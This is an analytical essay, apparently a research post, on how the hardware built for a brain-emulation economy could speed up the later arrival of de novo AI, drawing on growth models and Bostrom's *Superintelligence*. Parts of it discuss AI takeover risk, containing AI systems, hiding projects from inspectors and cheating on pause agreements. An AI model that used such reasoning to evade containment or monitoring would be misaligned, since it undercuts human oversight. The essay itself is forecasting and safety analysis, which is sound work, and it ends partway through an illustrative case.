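An AI that uses a lot of computing power can find customers today because it competes with people. If chips cost $2 an hour, an AI that does the work of a $200-an-hour lawyer can use up to 100 chips before it costs more than the lawyer. If it competed with an emulation that needs 20 chips, it could use only 20. Cheaper chips wouldn't help, because they would cut the emulation's costs by the same proportion. An AI that needed 50 chips could therefore sell today but not in an emulation economy. Developers would earn nothing from it while they improved it, and AI might go largely unnoticed until it was good enough to replace emulations in large numbers.

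This could matter if emulations had come to need extremely few chips. But current models seem to need between a fifth of a chip and about 15 chips per worker on tasks they can do, so they could already undercut an emulation that needs 20 chips on those tasks. If a halt left these models in service, AI would do some of the economy's work from the beginning.

Cheap emulations might discourage the development of better AI. If emulations charge $8 an hour, an AI that replaces them saves at most $8 for each hour of work, compared with $200 for replacing a human lawyer, and training a new model would still be expensive. But an economy with billions of emulations would have many more hours of work for a better AI to replace, so investment could rise or fall.

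### The record to late 2026

Progress in de novo AI has had one clear speed-up since 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines scores from many tests, the best reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year, up from 6 a year for the best models without reasoning.

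The change also came with a small jump. In September 2024 the trend line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the other line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts ignored jumps of less than ten years of progress. The 4.7-point estimate is rough, since the 90 per cent interval for o1-mini, the first reasoning model to hold the record, runs from 133 to 138. A stronger reasoning model, o1, added another six points in December 2024. From then until June 2026, no new record beat the previous one by much more than three points.

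Faster growth after a modest jump has precedents. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI and checked how well each predicted later results. On three measures, a pair of straight lines did best, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The fourth, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and training by trial and error works especially well. Progress may not have sped up nearly as much on work that is harder to check.

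The date of the change is also less certain than the two lines imply. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Epoch AI's method for finding speed-ups looks for a single break, but its *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the real change might be more continuous.

A jump in the index, which *General capability* compares with an IQ scale, is also hard to interpret because the distance between two scores depends on assumptions in the statistical model. A five-point gain at one level may not equal a five-point gain at another, and neither gain measures how many more jobs an AI can do.

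### Better software or more hardware

Most of the rise since the 2010s has come from software and hardware improving together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the computing used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. It also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a factor of about six for modern models and treats the saving as equivalent to having more hardware. If the efficiency gap widened sixfold a year, it would go from 1 to 1,000 in just under four years, compared with ten years if it doubled annually. Tadepalli notes that estimates of the rate of efficiency gain differ by a factor of about ten between sources.

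The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, is the best-known single invention in the field, but it brought only a modest jump. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credits it with a sevenfold reduction in the computing needed, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the computing saved by a better design can depend on how much hardware is available. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the kind of language model that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly low standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated the early transformer's advantage at about 350-fold. That is a long extrapolation,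 because their largest transformer had only 29 million adjustable numbers, but the direction of the result is fairly clear. By contrast, most of the smaller improvements they tested saved about the same proportion of computing at every size tried.

On this evidence, the transformer was a moderate improvement with 2017 hardware and became a very large one as companies bought more. The researchers use an estimate that the computing behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, or several thousandfold between 2017 and 2023. Capability climbed gradually partly because companies had to acquire all that hardware. Reasoning models may be following the same pattern, with the idea arriving first and the hardware later. In a forum comment that offers only limited evidence, Matheus Popst suggests that the recent speed-up could be temporary, because laboratories are expanding expensive new methods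 from a very low starting point.

### What emulations would change

In an emulation economy the hardware would already exist. Somebody who discovered the equivalent of the transformer could rent thousands of times as many chips as the first experiments used, without waiting six years for the industry to build them. The main delay would be connecting enough of them for a large training run. An idea whose value took from 2017 to 2023 to become clear might prove most of its value in a year or two. One good idea would therefore probably produce results more suddenly after emulations than it has in recent history.

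This also qualifies the step formula. The stock dropped out of the formula because the efficiency gap was a fixed number. If larger training runs produce more efficient AI, a larger stock can widen that gap, so the first premise has some effect on the size of the jump.

Emulated researchers could also shorten the climb by making discoveries faster. If they did a year's worth of present-day AI research every week, the four-year climb to a gap of 1,000 would take four weeks. Each new model would still be only slightly better than the last. Humans would have only those four weeks to adjust, though an emulation running at 52 times human speed would experience them as four years.

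The fourth premise is probably false if taken literally. AI would more likely take over some jobs before others, with the fastest change near the end. But the change would still not be small compared with the growth of hardware. If the transition took four years while the number of chips doubled annually, hardware would grow 16-fold, compared with a thousandfold for the efficiency gap. If it took four weeks while the number of chips doubled monthly, hardware would grow slightly less than twofold.

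## How fast capability would grow after AI arrives

Once de novo AI is running on the emulations' hardware, its owners can use some of that AI to design better AI. The fifth premise is that more hardware speeds up this work. Even if that is true, capability might grow quickly for a few months and then slow down, so initial and later growth need separate treatment.

### A research equation

Economists often describe innovation with an equation in which progress depends on how much research people do and how hard new ideas are to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt it to AI:

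rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, or how much work an AI gets out of a given amount of computing. F(K, L) is research effort, which combines computing for experiments, K, with research labour, L. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent φ describes how hard new ideas are to find, and if it is below 1, each further percentage gain in A is harder to find than the last. The constant θ sets the overall speed.

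AI changes how this equation behaves, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises with A. Suppose that AIs do all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

hardware^λ × A^(φ + λ − 1)

Having 50 times as many chips makes growth 50 times as fast at the start if λ is 1, and about seven times as fast if λ is 1/2. Whether growth then speeds up or slows down depends on φ + λ, which the number of chips doesn't affect.

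The table shows how long algorithms take to become a thousand times better. In the world without emulations, A initially grows fast enough to double in a year. The emulation economy has 50 times as much hardware, and λ is 1/2.

| φ + λ | What happens to growth | Ordinary stock | 50 times the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Each doubling takes longer | 88 years | 12.5 years |
| 1 | Steady doubling | 10 years | 17 months |
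| 1.5 | Each doubling takes less time | 2.8 years | 5 months |

The larger stock divides every time in the table by seven, so under this equation the fifth premise holds whatever the returns to research are. But bad returns can cancel the benefit, as the emulation economy in the top row takes longer than the ordinary world in the middle row.

Nobody knows which row is right for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips. Whitfill and Wu think φ + λ could be above 1 for software, but call the evidence mixed.

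### Whether each gain pays for the next

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, started in Chicago in 1942. On average, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that emerged after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

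AI research has the same two quantities: how much further improvement each improvement brings, and how long that further improvement takes. In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, an AI rewrites its software or buys more computers and benefits straight away, without waiting for new chip factories. An emulation economy would make this easier because many computers would already exist.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is today. They calculate that for progress to accelerate without more people or chips, AI research would have to become about 15 per cent more productive with each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, engineers at Anthropic went from little measurable benefit to a reported fourfold gain in productivity, or 9 per cent a point.

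Nine is 60 per cent of 15, so a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would eventually bring another 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 per cent. Feedback this strong more than doubles the effect of outside investment but fades without it. The estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. They also think the feedback is getting stronger, so it could pass the threshold soon.

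Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar threshold with a model that includes the delay. His reproduction number is

R = χ × a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that benefit is lost when ideas fail in testing or never reach the next model, and χ is the fraction that survives. The rate at which research gets harder is σ. If a is 3, half the benefit survives and σ is 2, then R is 0.75 and each gain produces a smaller one. If R is above 1, each gain produces a larger one.

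In Burtsev's basic model, extra research effort has no effect on R. It makes discoveries come faster, but it also uses up the easy ones faster. A large stock of hardware could therefore make progress very quick without making it self-sustaining.

The delay also limits how much hardware can help when R is above 1. If R is 2 and improvements take six months to reach the next generation of AI, a small lead can double at most every six months, even with unlimited chips. More chips could shorten the delay itself by speeding up training, but they would help less with tests that have to run one after another.

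### If the hardware is already there

Burtsev also asks what happens if software improves faster than anyone can build data centres. He puts AI research ability on a scale from 0, today's level, to 1, the most that current methods could achieve. He places human-level AI at 0.5 and far more capable AI at 0.8. Without feedback, it takes 24 years in his model to reach human level and another 72 to reach 0.8. Feedback too weak to push R above 1 cuts the 72 years to 53, while the strongest feedback he tries cuts them to less than six months.

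The hardware needed to run AI at level x is

C(x) = C(0.5) × e^(κ(x − 0.5))

Burtsev sets κ so that AI with a capability of 0.8 needs 100 times as much hardware as human-level AI, and lets hardware grow by about 28 per cent a year. Headroom is the hardware that exists when the software reaches human level, divided by what human-level AI needs. With fairly weak feedback and headroom of 8, hardware never holds AI back. If headroom is 2, hardware runs short as capability rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If headroom is 0.75, there isn't enough hardware even for human-level AI when its software is ready.

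If a world without emulations has headroom of 2, an emulation economy with 50 times the hardware has headroom of 100. The table gives the years from human-level AI to 0.8. The times without a hardware limit are Burtsev's, and the others follow from his equations.

| Feedback strength (a) | No hardware limit | Headroom of 2 | Headroom of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.8 | 15.6 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 15.6 | 2.7 |
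| 15 | 0.45 | 15.6 | 0.45 |

When headroom is 2, better software doesn't shorten the wait, because hardware takes 15.6 years to grow the remaining 50-fold. The emulations' stock of chips removes that wait. It saves about four years if feedback is weak and 15 if feedback is strong, so it matters most when software could improve very quickly. If factories could double the world's hardware every year, the wait at headroom of 2 would be 5.6 years, so the stock would save less time.

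All these numbers are illustrative, and headroom of 2 may be much too low for trained AI. The machines that trained a human-level AI could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, with or without an emulation economy. If a more capable AI needed 100 times as much hardware per copy, there would still be enough for thousands of copies. The hardware built for emulations would then matter only if the better AI needed enormous training runs or was useful mainly in huge numbers. That hardware might be poorly connected for large training runs, but it could run the copies.

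### Hardware that grows while AI waits

A long pause in AI development would have some of the same effects as an emulation economy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop improving their best AI while their data centres continue to expand. Progress follows

rate of progress = research productivity × (research share × hardware)^½

Hardware doubles every six months. Research productivity depends on how capable the AI already is, and rises tenfold between AI that can automate programming and AI that surpasses top experts in every field. At full speed, progress from the first to the second takes 18 months, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

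After a pause, the researchers would have more hardware for every stage of the climb. The full climb would take 11.2 months after a one-year pause, instead of 18 with no pause. It would take 6.5 months after two years and 3.6 months after three, when the researchers would have 64 times the hardware. The pause would still delay the final result. With a three-year pause, the wait and the climb would together take 39.6 months, compared with 18 without one.

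Cheating also becomes easier as the pause continues. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years it would need 5.7 months, although the visible gap hasn't changed. The leader then has less time to detect the work and respond, so monitoring has to become more intensive. In Gan's main example, the agreement is worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9. If hardware doubles every three months, it is worthwhile only until month 10.9. An emulation economy under a ban on de novo AI could face the same problem much sooner, since its hardware might grow even faster.

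In the model, if 50 times as much hardware already exists, research starts about seven times as fast, and the rise in capability that would otherwise take 18 months takes four. A rise that would otherwise take 36 months takes 12.

A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), calculates what share of its computing a laboratory would need to keep to the original schedule. After hardware has grown for a year, the share falls from half to an eighth. With 50 times the hardware, it falls to 1 per cent. A law that let de novo AI researchers use 1 per cent of the emulations' machines would therefore bring the climb back to 18 months, and letting them use half would shorten it to four months. Protecting the emulations' hardware could slow AI down a great deal, but only if the protection covered nearly all of it.

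Gan assumes that hardware keeps growing at the same rate, which fits an emulation economy better than a real pause. In a real pause, AI companies that can't train better models might order fewer chips, whereas emulations would keep buying them.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. During Gan's pause, the hardware belongs to AI developers and suits their work. In an emulation economy, emulations would own or rent most of the hardware, and the best chips for emulation might be poor at training AI. Gan also freezes AI capability during the pause. Unless a law stopped them, emulated researchers would keep improving AI as their hardware grew, so AI development would not restart suddenly with years of unused computing power.

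### Shulman's emulated engineers

Emulations might set off an intelligence explosion before anyone builds human-level de novo AI. Shulman argued for this possibility in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), imagining a billion-dollar project whose several thousand engineers make emulations steadily cheaper. Eventually, running a copy of one of those engineers costs less than hiring another person. The copy already knows the project, can run fast to learn an unfamiliar subject, and can then be copied again. From then on, the project is short of computers rather than engineers.

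Shulman measured the project's knowledge in years of research work. It grows according to

growth of knowledge = hardware × emulated researchers per unit of hardware

As knowledge accumulates, each unit of hardware can run more researchers, who then add knowledge faster. A government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms, which Shulman thinks would be enough to run many millions of copies. A private firm might raise the money by having fast emulations write music, books and games, then selling these works online without saying who made them. It might also secretly ask a few dozen billionaires for time on their machines.

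Shulman claimed that ten times the hardware could turn steady growth into an immediate explosion. His equation supports a tenfold increase in the speed of growth. But if each new discovery raised efficiency less than the last, the extra hardware would only make growth slow down sooner.

His scenario also depends on a lot of cheap hardware being available when emulation becomes possible. If each emulation needed 20,000 chips, ten million chips would run only 500 engineers, fewer than the project already employed. If each needed 100, the same chips would run 100,000 engineers, which could make a large difference. Shulman's case is strongest if neuroscience is the last obstacle to emulation and computers are plentiful by the time scientists overcome it.

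### Hanson on adding more researchers

Hanson doubts that huge numbers of fast researchers would speed up AI progress nearly as much as it might seem. He considers a million emulations working on AI, each 100 times as productive as an average researcher and running a million times as fast. He compares them with about a thousand average researchers, a figure that is now well out of date. If progress were proportional to research effort, progress would be 100 billion times as fast, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

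Hanson first objects that a million emulations at a million times human speed use as much hardware as a trillion at ordinary speed, so the emulation economy would have to grow enormously before it could run them. He also doubts the hundredfold productivity, because people who published far more than their colleagues in one field might not do so in another. More generally, he thinks most useful innovation happens outside formal research, and that measured progress in some fields has grown with only about the square root of the number of researchers. If progress were proportional to research spending, countries that spent more on research should have grown much faster, and he sees little sign that they did.

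The square-root rule alone doesn't slow progress enough to allow a long age of emulations. In the same extreme example, it still gives a speed-up of about 300,000, so the three centuries of work take eight hours. Hanson's point about cost lengthens the estimate more. If the economy could afford a million average researchers at human speed, the square-root rule would give a 32-fold speed-up, and the work would take more than nine years. A hundred million researchers would need about a year, which is still a long time in an economy that doubles every month.

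Hanson thinks emulated researchers would speed up most fields together. That seems right for fields that depend mainly on thinking, but drug trials and chip factories can't speed up as easily as software research.

Yudkowsky points out that Hanson's growth model contains no minds smarter than existing people. Adding a thousand ordinary physicists might achieve little if the problem needs an idea none of them can have. De novo AI that could have such ideas would make progress that a study of team sizes wouldn't predict. Hanson's evidence is therefore more convincing for copies of human researchers than for de novo AI.

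### Researchers or experiments

An emulation economy would have plenty of researchers, so the main shortage might be computing power for experiments. Having a thousand ideas for training AI may help little if there are only enough chips to test ten of them.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experimental computing. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how the firms' mix of staff and chips changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if one input can largely replace the other and near zero if the two have to increase together.

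Based on the total computing used for experiments, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing was 2.58, so researchers could largely make up for missing chips. But experiments need more computing as the best models get bigger. Based on the number of experiments close to the size of a leading model, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. In that case, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

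Neither answer is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had little information about how firms divided their computing, so they assumed that research always used a third as much as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a changing ratio could seriously distort both results.

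If labour can replace experiments, an explosion requires φ + λ to be above 1. If it can't, φ alone must be above 1, and then even a fixed number of human researchers would make progress explode. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. Tadepalli doesn't address this question, because his model covers only how AI thinking replaces human thinking.

Suppose the elasticity is 1/2 and labour and experiments start out equally important. Unlimited labour would then only double research effort. If emulations had already multiplied the number of researchers by 100, they would have achieved 98 per cent of that increase, and no number of AI researchers could add more than about 1 per cent to the total. De novo AI would therefore add little by doing more research work, though it might still choose better experiments.

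A shortage of experiments could make the emulations' hardware more important, because the machines could run both researchers and experiments. With 50 times the computing for experiments, the limit on research effort would be 50 times as high. The gain would be smaller if developers used the extra chips to train much larger models, since each realistic experiment would then need to be larger too.

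As with the transformer, more hardware could also make existing ideas more useful. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training hardware and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A is 1,000 and T is 10, capability is 100. Raising T to 500 brings capability to 250,000, a 2,500-fold gain from 50 times the hardware, because T had limited how much the algorithms could contribute. Real algorithms are unlikely to fit this formula so neatly. People also have little reason to search for methods that need far more hardware than anyone owns, but emulated researchers would see that hardware all around them.

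AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI that improves only one of two processes that both need computing. If each uses half the total, eliminating the first one's computing only doubles overall efficiency, because the second still needs its half. Emulated researchers could keep working on the second process, so progress would be less likely to stall completely, but it would still slow to their pace unless AI learned to do their part too.

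Historical estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, among others, suggest that software progress doesn't accelerate with a fixed number of researchers unless something else grows too, such as the research ability of AI. Cunningham and colleagues add economic feedback, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. An emulation economy would already have made much of that investment, so the early gains from better AI could come without waiting for AI revenue. Later gains would need new hardware, and the speed at which factories could make it would then limit growth.

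### What emulations have already found

How fast capability grows after AI arrives also depends on what emulated researchers have left for it to discover. They would have spent much of their time trying to get more thinking out of each chip. Some of their discoveries, such as better compilers and faster links between chips, would help de novo AI from the first day. De novo AI would therefore start out more capable but have fewer easy improvements left to make.

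Burtsev's model gives a rough idea of the effect. If a = 6 and every benefit survives into the next generation, R is 3 before researchers have used any of the available opportunities. It falls to 1.5 once they have used half and to 0.9 once they have used 70 per cent. AI that arrived at that point would still improve, perhaps quickly at first if it had plenty of hardware, but its gains would no longer build on one another.

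A new method can open up more opportunities and push R back above 1. If de novo AI came from one key idea that emulated researchers had missed for decades, most of its improvements might still be undiscovered when it arrived. If it came from thousands of small changes, the researchers would probably have found many of those improvements already. But trimming emulations is a different problem from designing AI, so even a very efficient emulation economy might have left many AI improvements undiscovered.

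## What the overhang does to Bostrom's comparison of the two paths

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether humanity would be safer if emulations came before de novo AI. He weighs two dangerous transitions against one, but doesn't consider how much hardware the emulations would cause people to build. Including that hardware weakens some parts of his argument and has little effect on others.

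### What Bostrom concluded

If de novo AI arrives first, Bostrom counts one dangerous transition. Mature AI would be the more powerful technology, so the later arrival of emulations would change little. If emulations arrive first, people have to survive that and then survive the arrival of AI as well. Let p1 and p2 be the chances that each transition ends in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. A note to the chapter gives

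total risk = p1 + (1 − p1) × p2

because only a civilisation that gets through the first transition can fail at the second.

Suppose the arrival of emulations carries a 5 per cent risk. If AI would carry a 20 per cent risk without emulations, then developing emulations first is safer only if it brings the risk from AI below 16 per cent. If AI alone would carry a 60 per cent risk, bringing it below 58 per cent is enough. If AI alone would carry a 6 per cent risk, it would have to fall to about 1 per cent. The extra transition is therefore worth the added risk mainly for people who think humanity would handle AI badly. Bostrom similarly says that the emulation-first path should attract only somebody "quite pessimistic" about how biological humanity would manage.

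Bostrom is more favourable about the second transition taken by itself. He writes that "it looks like the risk of the AI transition would be reduced" if emulations came first, but he calls it "very unclear" how the total risk across both transitions compares. Anyone who says that the overhang would make the arrival of AI worse is therefore disagreeing with him about the second transition, which is separate from his worry about having two.

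The two claims are easy to mix up. In the summary *Superintelligence 27*, Grace correctly reports that Bostrom expects a less explosive second transition, but the closing line says that emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, whereas the book's sentence is about the transition to AI. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) reads Bostrom as leaning towards AI first, which seems a fair reading of his view of the total risk.

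Bostrom gives several reasons to expect the second transition to be safer. Emulations would run at digital speeds and might far outnumber biological people, so the gap between the AI and those trying to control it would be smaller. He calls this reason "not too weighty", because AI could still be far ahead. The emulations might also be smarter than most people, if only because their makers had chosen some of the smartest people to emulate.

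Bostrom's remaining argument depends on the front-runner's lead. If a project were six months ahead of its rivals and ran its emulations at 100,000 times human speed, the emulations could spend 50,000 subjective years on the control problem, which is how to make a superintelligent AI do what its makers intend. If the project used its lead to form a singleton, his term for a single authority with no serious rival, its researchers could take as long as they liked.

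### Why abundant hardware worries him

A few pages earlier, Bostrom tentatively concludes that people should not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. When computers improve quickly, programmers spend less time exploiting each generation of machines. AI is then more likely to arrive when computers are already well past the minimum it needs, and this hardware overhang makes the takeoff faster.

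A faster takeoff leaves less time to respond as it happens. Plentiful hardware also makes an AI harder to contain, since keeping it off most of the world's computers does little good if it needs only a few to run. Large projects also lose the advantage of affording better machines, which is bad if they tend to be more careful. But Bostrom allows that a small team might be preferable if the control problem is so hard that only an exceptionally able team could solve it, and if small teams vary more in ability.

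Bostrom also worries that fast computers encourage brute-force approaches, such as evolving programs by trial and error, which may produce systems that nobody understands well enough to control. But a fast takeoff makes a singleton more likely, and a singleton might prevent later conflicts between rival powers.

Bostrom doesn't apply any of this to the hardware that emulations would leave behind, but most of it applies there too. Suppose a careless project needs 10,000 chips to build a dangerous AI. That is one chip in 10,000 if the world has 100 million chips, and one in a million if it has 10 billion, so inspectors would find the project much harder to spot in the second case.

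The project's rent would probably fall too. If emulations that earn $200 an hour need 100 chips each, a chip-hour costs about $2 and the careless project pays $20,000 an hour. If they need 20,000 chips each, a chip-hour costs 1 cent and the project pays $100 an hour, which many more teams could afford. Bostrom describes a simple model of an AI race in which adding teams increases the danger, because each team is less likely to win and so has more reason to skimp on safety.

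How much a shorter takeoff matters depends on the lengths involved. Bostrom points out that the risk might hardly differ between a takeoff of 20 milliseconds and one of 20 hours, since earlier preparations would decide the outcome in either case. A reduction from 18 months to four, estimated from the growth models in the previous section for 50 times the hardware, seems more serious. In 18 months, governments can pass laws and shut down data centres, though they might well not do so.

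### Inefficient emulations and the second jump

In his comparison, Bostrom mentions hardware overhang as a point in emulation's favour. Emulations use computers less efficiently than AI can, so perhaps fewer of them would fit on the existing machines and the first transition would be slower. But the same inefficiency means that de novo AI can gain more later by using the hardware better. The number of AIs that will fit on the existing chips is the number of emulations that fit, multiplied by how many times more efficient AI is.

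If the world has 100 million chips and an AI needs ten, it can run 10 million AIs. If an emulation needs 20,000 chips, the world can first run 5,000 emulations, and AI later multiplies the machine workforce by 2,000. If an emulation needs only 100 chips, the world can run a million, and AI multiplies the workforce by ten. Less efficient emulations therefore make the first jump, when emulations arrive, smaller and the second, when AI arrives, proportionally larger. Any hardware built in between increases the second jump further.

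That is a poor exchange if the second jump is the more dangerous one, as Eth thinks. He expects the first emulations to be fairly manageable because the world already contains billions of human-level minds, none of which has taken it over, and because the brain's messy structure would make an emulation slow to improve. De novo AI might have neither limitation.

Grace doubts that the first transition would be slower in any case. In *Superintelligence 27* she notes an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. Elsewhere she compares this to picking the lock on a nearby vault where an advanced civilisation has left its nanotechnology. People could gradually get better at picking locks for years without getting any nanotechnology, and then the vault would open. Copying a brain could be like that, because the people doing it would be taking over a finished technology instead of developing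 one.

One reply to Grace was that researchers would learn useful principles from the brain well before they could copy it whole, so some benefits would come earlier. That seems likely, but it also makes pure emulation less likely to come first, since those principles could be used in AI. If emulation succeeded while the brain was still poorly understood, it would stay inefficient, and Grace's abrupt jump looks quite plausible in that case. The world could then have a sudden first transition and still face a wide efficiency gap at the second.

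### Which of his grounds survive

A large overhang does the most damage to the emulations' numerical advantage, because emulations and AIs run on the same chips. As owners switch chips to AI, the number of emulated overseers falls. With an efficiency gap of 1,000, switching a tenth of the chips produces 111 AI workers for every remaining emulation, and switching half produces 1,000. With a gap of 20, the figures are about 2 and 20. Bostrom's argument works tolerably well when the gap is 20 but badly when it is 1,000.

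The speeds he imagines are also far beyond what current hardware allows. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the ceiling at roughly five times human speed. Its simulated brain advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all 20,000 or so chips must finish one step before any of them begins the next. Running at five times human speed leaves 20 microseconds for each step. Running at ten times leaves 10, but the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes about 11. At Bostrom's 100,000 times human speed, a step would last one nanosecond. Future hardware might manage that, but probably not as a hall full of separate processors, because light travels only 30 centimetres in a nanosecond.

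One part of the argument about speed is stronger. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson observes that human minds are stuck in biological hardware that hardly improves, while artificial software runs on computers that improve fast. Once emulations exist, AI loses that advantage over them. Salamon makes a related point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. If computers become ten times faster, an experimental AI thinks ten times faster from a human programmer's viewpoint, but an emulated programmer speeds up as well, so the AI looks no faster to her. This would help the people watching a single AI, even in an economy full of chips. It wouldn't help them deal with a large number of AIs, or with an AI design that gets more thinking out of each chip.

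The overhang leaves the argument about smarter overseers mostly intact, since that argument doesn't depend on the size of the hardware stock. Bostrom thinks the control problem requires reasoning more than experience, so clever people might make more progress on it than a larger number of ordinary ones. Eth draws on Hanson's predictions that emulations would be more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and would prepare more carefully for big disasters. He adds that AIs could learn human values faster from emulations than from biological people, because emulations could supply more examples and corrections in the same time.

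But Eth also recognizes that employers in a competitive economy would choose emulations for profit, not ethics, and that tight competition might lead firms to neglect safety. Fidelity is another problem. The memo warns that small errors in how an emulated brain learns could act like a drug, leaving the emulation effectively drunk or insane. An employer would soon notice that in a plumber, but might take longer to notice slightly altered values in a safety researcher. In his 2010 paper, Shulman raised the further possibility that emulation clans' close coordination could help solve global problems, or could let them override everyone else's values.

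The front-runner's lead is most valuable when hardware is already plentiful at the *first* transition. Salamon supposes a lead of four years, which she says the United States had with the atomic bomb. If there is enough hardware to run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, those four years allow 4,000 years of thought. At the memo's ceiling of five times human speed, they allow 20, and Bostrom's six months allow two and a half. Twenty extra years of thought would still be valuable, but they are far less than fifty millennia.

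By the time an emulation economy had filled the world with data centres, its front-runner would normally have lost its lead, because its rivals would have emulations too. The lead and the large emulated population would therefore not exist at the same time, unless the front-runner had used its lead to control what everyone else did with their computers. In that case the overhang would matter much less, because nobody could use the chips for AI without permission.

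Another difficulty is that emulation gives more thinking time to careless AI researchers as well as careful ones, as a participant in the thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* pointed out. Unless the careful group gets most of the emulations, its chance of winning the race may be no better than before. Another participant replied that such a race would at least be fairer, so the careful group might need only a small margin, and that whoever dominated emulation would have no pressing reason to build AI at all. A large stock of rentable hardware strengthens the first participant's objection, because it makes it hard for anyone to dominate emulation.

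### The world without emulations

To know whether emulations make the arrival of AI more explosive, we still have to compare the emulation economy's hardware with the hardware that would have existed when AI arrived if nobody had built emulations.

The comparison is sensitive to how quickly emulated researchers find AI. In Hanson's example, AI is ten economic doublings away with or without emulations. If the emulation economy spends half its output on computers instead of 1 per cent, it ends up with perhaps 50 times the hardware. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he considers whether emulations would help AI research in particular, because researchers could inspect emulated brains in detail. He likens this to learning programming from someone else's tangled code, and doubts that it would even double the pace of AI research relative to other fields.

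Doubling the relative pace would, however, remove most of the extra overhang. AI would arrive after five economic doublings instead of ten, when hardware had grown 32-fold instead of 1,024-fold, so the emulation economy would have only about 1.6 times as much hardware as the other world. If the relative pace tripled, it would have about half as much, and so a smaller overhang. The fiftyfold advantage would return if copying emulations produced as much growth as innovation did, which Hanson thinks is possible. Nobody has good evidence on any of these ratios.

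Sandberg's 2010 suggestion also depends on them. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he hoped that an early emulation transition, while hardware was still scarce, could save the world from a late and sharp arrival of AI. He wrote that most societies would be unprepared for a late arrival, and that the strong advantage of moving first would tempt developers to compromise on safety. Bostrom similarly suggests in his notes that bringing emulation forward would reduce hardware overhang, but also preparation time.

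An obvious objection is that Sandberg's plan only postpones the overhang, because the emulations would then pay for much more hardware. Sandberg also considered deliberately slowing Moore's law as a precaution, and an emulation economy would speed it up. Whether the objection holds depends on whether, before emulated researchers develop AI, factories build more hardware than there would be on the other path.

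### A case each way

The following two cases use invented numbers to show how far apart the outcomes can be. Both start with 100 million chips, about the number that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes from a forecast for the end of 2027. In both, each AI needs one chip, and a tenth of all chips switch to running AI soon after it arrives.

In the case where emulations make things worse, governments ban AI research for ten years and emulations arrive at the start of the ban. Each emulation needs 1,000 chips, and the emulations' owners keep buying chips until there are 10 billion, enough for 10 million emulations. At today's efficiency those chips would use about three times the world's electricity, so the case assumes more efficient ones. Without emulations, the ban would have given AI companies little reason to expand, and the number of chips would only have doubled.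 When the ban ends and AI arrives, it starts with a billion workers, compared with 20 million if there had been no emulations.

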